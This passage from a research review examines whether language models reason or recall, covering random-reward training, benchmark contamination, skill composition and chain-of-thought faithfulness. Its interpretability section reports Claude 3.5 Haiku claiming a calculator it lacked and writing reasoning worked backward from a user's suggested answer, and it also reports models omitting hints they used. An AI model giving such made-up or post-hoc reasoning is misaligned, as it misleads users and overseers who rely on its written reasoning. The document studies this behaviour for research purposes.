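The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* explains how a coin toss can strengthen a habit at all. Random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down. But GRPO also uses clipping, which ignores a reward that would push a probability further once it has moved too far, and keeps a reward that would push it back. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a limit of 20%:

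- A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Its probability can drift past either one, so clipping pushes it back down about as often as back up.
- A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit. Clipping sometimes pushes it up and never pushes it down.

Random rewards tend to make likely tokens even more likely. A model that already favours good solutions therefore improves, while one that favours bad solutions may get worse.

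### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen already favoured answers it had memorised from the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and gave the correct final answer to 53.6%. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark released after the Qwen models, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

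In one example, researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B, a related general-purpose model, only the first 40% of a question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question, which asks how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. The rest of the question can't be deduced from its opening words, so the model recalled it.

Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps that no model could have seen. For 5-step and 10-step problems separately, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards steadily improved its results. Random rewards did not reliably do so, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

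The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of contamination, because the new problems were also of a different kind. They required long calculations with decimals, where writing Python without running it helps little. The rewards also differed, because the model earned partial credit for answers close to the right number. If training strengthened the model's habit of writing code, it could therefore have raised scores on MATH-500 but not on these problems, even if the model had memorised nothing.

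Two years of the same competition, AIME, allow a closer comparison. In the study by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The difference also suggests contamination, although each competition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

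Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model did much worse when researchers put the question in its official chat format. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from training on MATH-500 only brought the model back to the score it already had without that format.

Later studies disagree. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the idea that such training switches Qwen to retrieving stored answers, and looks for the switch in the model's layers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects that researchers had found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500, not in the questions used for training. This doesn't rule out recall, because a model that retrieved stored answers to the test questions would score higher on the test.

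Gains in other models are harder to explain by contamination. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that bad rewards also helped a Llama model, but only on two types of task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the random tokens, even though the prompts contained no problem. The paper concludes that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations, and describes the question as open.

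These explanations can all be partly right. The most useful result for the wider dispute is that, after training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on the new arithmetic than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Neither a coin toss nor memorised answers can explain that improvement, although 16 attempts are too few to show that the untrained model could never have done as well.

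### Building new combinations of known skills

Training might also teach a model to combine skills it already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies this using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 33 from 4, 12 and 15 with (4 × 12) − 15. Each part of a solution, such as 4 × 12, is a smaller calculation that the model can reuse in other solutions.

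After reinforcement learning, the model could solve games with more numbers than it had trained on and find solutions with unfamiliar structures. It learned balanced structures such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deep, lopsided ones. It remained weak at lopsided structures where the second part of each operation needs further calculation, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had more control over what the model knew. They used 24 invented functions that change a string of letters. If one function reversed a string and another repeated it, applying both to "roll" would give "llorllor". The model first learned to imitate worked examples that combined three functions. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, with rewards based only on the final string. The table shows its accuracy on new combinations of four functions.

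| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 4.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on combinations of three | 42.6% |

The model can't have recalled these combinations of functions, because neither stage of training included them. Practising the functions one at a time helped much less than practising combinations, so the model seems to have learned something about passing a result from one step to the next. It did best on new combinations when the two training stages used different combinations from each other.

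A model's accuracy after reinforcement learning also depends on what it learned beforehand. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of the earlier worked examples, the model's final accuracy on new combinations of three functions fell from 55% to 36%, even though the reinforcement learning stage included every function.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter version of this limit using chains of problems in a form of clock arithmetic. Reinforcement learning taught the model to solve longer chains when the worked examples included some two-part chains, but brought no improvement when they included only single problems, even though the model had all the skills it needed. The paper notes that this is in tension with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it had only learned separately.

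*OMEGA* (2025) had also found that combining skills was difficult. Models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills became good at each, often with accuracy above 69%, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two of them together. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models directly on combined problems. It joined ordinary mathematics questions so that the answer to one became a number in the next, as if a café bought all 33 of the baker's remaining rolls and then had to share them among its tables. After training on pairs of questions, models did better on chains of three:

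| Model size | Trained on single questions | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

A general gain in reliability, without any improvement in combining skills, could explain the smallest model's whole improvement. A model that gets each part right 74% of the time completes three parts about 41% of the time, and one that gets each part right 89% of the time completes them about 70% of the time. The string experiments are better evidence that models learn to combine skills, because they compare practice on single functions with practice on combinations.

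In these experiments, reinforcement learning made models much better at combining known steps in a new order, which counts as reasoning under this report's definition. The models usually had to see some combined examples first, and none of the experiments shows a model inventing a step it lacked. The experiments also used small models and simple tasks. Shao and colleagues think training brings out abilities the model already has, but they also limit this view to the amounts of computing power typical of open research.

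## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Reasoning models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps could look like a record of how the model reached its answer even if they had no effect on it, or if the model generated them to fit an answer it already had.

### Why writing steps can help

A transformer with 32 layers can do only 32 layers of work in sequence before it produces a token. It can then read that token as input, so a result from the top layer becomes available to the bottom layer for the next token. A model that writes 100 tokens can therefore do up to 3,200 layers of work in sequence.

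Suppose a coin is under the first of five cups, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 4, then 4 and 2, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5. A model can write the coin's position after each swap: 4, 2, 2, 5. Each step needs only the last written position and the next swap. A model that answers immediately has to work through all four swaps inside its layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much writing can add. Their results depend on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the question:

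- With no written steps, a transformer can't solve some simple sequential problems at every length. Following the coin through any number of swaps is one of them.
- If the steps grow with the logarithm of the length, so that a question of 1,000 tokens gets about 10 steps, the model gains little.
- If the steps grow in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow any finite-state machine, which is a device that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. The coin is an example with five states.
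- If the steps can grow as a power of the length, such as its square, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a power of the length.

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result by Li and colleagues, in which written steps make up for a lack of layers on problems that must be worked through in order.

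The limits rest on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, and they apply to questions of unlimited length. A model could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so cover 65,536 swaps in 16 rounds. The limits therefore don't imply that a 32-layer model must fail on four swaps or four hundred. The positive results use an idealised transformer, and they show that suitable weights exist but not that training would produce them.

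Models fail on much shorter problems when they answer immediately than when they write out their reasoning first. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 13 models to track four objects through a series of swaps, with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, 12 of the 13 could follow longer series, and the median improvement was 4.6-fold.

One experiment tested whether the written steps determined the answer when Gemma 4 26B tracked objects through a series of swaps. Researchers replaced the model's internal activity at the last swap with activity from a different series. When the model answered immediately, this often moved its answer towards that of the other series. When it reasoned first, it reread the swaps and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases. This is good evidence that the model worked out the objects' positions again as it wrote,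 though it comes from one model and one task.

### Steps carried out, made up and worked backward

Written steps don't always do this work. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three pieces of reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In the first case, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that it carried out the step it wrote, computing the square root of 64, which is 8, and using that to get 0.8.

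In the second case, Haiku had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, so Haiku seems to have guessed. But the graph is incomplete, and Haiku might have used some knowledge of which values cosines tend to take.

The third problem used the same cosine, but in the prompt a person also claimed to have calculated a final answer of 4 by hand. After finding the cosine, Haiku would need to multiply it by 5. According to the graph, Haiku divided the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the cosine. The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so a reader could mistake 0.8 for an honest approximation.

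The researchers tested the backward route by suppressing the features for "4", "5" and dividing by 5, which moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer in the cosine problem, Haiku consistently wrote steps that ended at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, despite the changed suggestion and some second-guessing, it always found that the root of 64 is 8 and ended with the correct answer.

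The examples are artificial, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. They also could not explain why Haiku used the suggestion, because attribution graphs don't explain attention. The examples show that all three kinds of step exist but not how common each is. Like the made-up and backward steps, Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match its attribution graph.

### Hints that models leave out

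Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer, without looking inside the model. For example, they could add a note to the baker's question saying that a professor got 29. If the model answered 33 without the note and 29 with it, the note probably changed the answer. The researchers can then check whether the written reasoning mentions the note.

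In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested how often reasoning models mention a hint they have used, and found that the models don't always mention it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues cite this paper in *Thinking to Recall* (2026) as evidence that reasoning models write steps that don't match how they reach their answers.

Written reasoning that leaves out a hint the model used is incomplete, but parts of it may still have helped produce the answer. The model might have used the professor's 29 to decide where to stop and still have done some of the arithmetic it wrote. Training on human approval could make such omissions harder to notice, since it can make wrong answers more convincing.

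Another test is to corrupt or remove written steps and check whether the answer changes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lanham and colleagues in which models often gave the same final answer after these changes. In those cases, the model didn't need the steps and may have recalled the answer or worked it out internally.

### Writing in order to remember

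People often take a long chain of thought as a sign that the model is not simply recalling. Gekhman and colleagues tested models on questions that require almost no reasoning, such as what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame.

Researchers tested three models, with reasoning switched on and off, on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Each model could answer more questions in both sets with reasoning on. With up to 100 attempts per question, the share it could answer nearly doubled in some cases. SimpleQA-Verified labels about a tenth of its questions as needing several steps. The researchers found no evidence that reasoning helped more with these, but there were so few that the test could have missed a difference.

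To find out why reasoning helped, researchers in one study replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the length of the original reasoning. The table shows accuracy with one attempt. The figures for full reasoning come from a separate comparison in the same study.

| What came before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
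| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

By these figures, meaningless filler gave about 77% of the gain on the first set and 87% on the second. Some of that may be because the model is better trained to answer with reasoning switched on, so the researchers also tried the filler sentence only once. This helped less than repeating it, so the extra length mattered too. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and no amount of filler fully matched real reasoning.

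Filler can't pass on results the way written cup positions do, because its words are the same whatever the model has worked out. But it gives the model more positions at which its layers can process the question, and the final position can attend to all of them. Earlier studies found that filler had no effect, and later ones trained models specifically to use it. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that modern reasoning models learn to use the extra positions as a side effect of their training.

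The rest of the gain seems to come from the content of the reasoning. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini answered wrongly without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that linked the answer to the question, and gave the remaining facts to the model with its reasoning switched off. In the Nepal example, the model named the right king when given the facts, and the seventh when given filler of the same length. Across both question sets, facts helped more than filler of similar length.

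The researchers removed only statements that gave the answer away, so the correct name could still appear elsewhere in a list. In such cases, the model may have picked the name from the list rather than recalled it. The multiple-choice tests of the reversal curse suggest that recognising a name is easier than recalling it.

A drawback of writing related facts is that the model may invent them. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was correct 71.1% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Some of this difference is probably because hard questions cause errors in both the facts and the answer. But even among attempts at the same question, those with false facts had wrong answers more often.

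Writing out reasoning can help a model retrieve something it has stored, so the presence of written reasoning is not evidence against recall. A model that gives a stored date or name has still recalled it, however many paragraphs it writes first. With a mathematics problem, a model might similarly restate the question, mention a related theorem, and then retrieve a published solution that it could not have retrieved immediately.

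### Correct counts without counting

In their main experiment, Dai and Fan gave models the simpler task of counting identical items in a list such as "a, a, a, a". They defined a model's counting capacity as the list length up to which it usually gives the exact number. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

The researchers then read the reasoning behind 80 correct answers on lists longer than the model's capacity. In 30 of them, the model never carried out a count. One model with a capacity of 132 stopped its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. Of 697 wrong answers, 434 could not be derived from the visible reasoning.

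Some of the 30 may be lucky guesses. A model that picks a number at random within ten of the true count is right one time in 21, and Dai and Fan looked at many attempts. Some companies also show only a summary of a model's reasoning, and the summary could leave out a count that was in the full reasoning.

However, models can keep a count without writing it down. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, researchers replaced the model's internal activity at the last few items of a list with activity from a list of another length. The model then continued from the other list's count in 10 of 13 cases. This makes it plausible that some of the correct answers came from an internal count and depended little on the written text. The experiment doesn't show that this happened in the 30 cases, which came from longer lists and mostly from other models.

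Written reasoning didn't generally make the models better at counting. In 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that a written step helps only if the model can match it to a place in the question. For example, "The coin is now under cup 2" matches a particular swap, but "50 so far" doesn't help the model find the fiftieth of several hundred identical letters.

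### Is chain of thought a "mirage"?

Zhao and colleagues argue that written reasoning imitates reasoning in the training data and works only on questions close to those data. They call it a "mirage" beyond that range.

They support the claim with a mathematical bound:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible error on one question, and n is the number of training examples. Δ measures how much the test questions differ from the training questions, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

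If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, B is 1. The bound is then at least 2 for questions with no overlap with the training data, but an error rate can't exceed 1. A model would therefore satisfy the bound whether it got all of these questions right or all of them wrong. The formula can guarantee good results near the training data, but it doesn't predict failure elsewhere, so the claim depends on the experiments.

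For these experiments, the researchers trained models from scratch on short strings of letters, so they knew everything the models had seen. The two main operations were shifting each letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns ROLL into EBYY, and moving the first letter to the end, which turns ROLL into OLLR. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write the resulting string after each one.

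On familiar pairs of operations, the models got every step and answer right. The table shows two tests with unfamiliar pairs.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift–shift, shift–move, move–shift | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Shift–move | Move–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first test, the models wrote the right intermediate string but then gave the wrong answer. In the second, they wrote the steps in the order they had learned. They still got the right answer because the steps turn ROLL into BYYE in either order.

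Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns. But the training data had only two operations, so the models could also have learned a misleading rule from it. In the first test, every training example that began with a move continued with a shift, so the rule "after a move, always shift" fitted all the data. Training on more varied combinations can give a different result, as it did in Kong and colleagues' study of invented functions.

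The models also learned missing pairs quickly, generally needing only about 15 examples of a pair per 100,000 training examples. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models depend on similar patterns in the training data. But so few examples can't contain the answers for all the other strings, so the models must have learned a procedure for the new pair. However, models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to make four.

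Critics object that studying such small models may teach us little about large ones. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is chain of thought reasoning of LLMs a mirage* points out that an early model in the study had four layers and vectors of only 32 numbers, and compares it to a fruit fly's brain. In a blog post, Sean Goedecke argues that models of this size can't keep track of several possible solutions at once. He adds that real reasoning models often change direction, with words such as "wait", and that the letter task gives a model no opportunity to do so.

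The current version of the study partly answers the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found similar failures. They also further trained two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the letter strings and got similar results. But training a large model on a narrow task can teach it narrow habits, so this doesn't show how the model reasons about ordinary questions. The current version also doesn't address Goedecke's point about changing direction.

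Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a question is from the private training data of commercial models, which makes the claim hard to test on those models. Its supporters can attribute any correct answer to similar training text and any wrong answer to its absence, unless they say in advance which questions are too far from the data for the model to solve.
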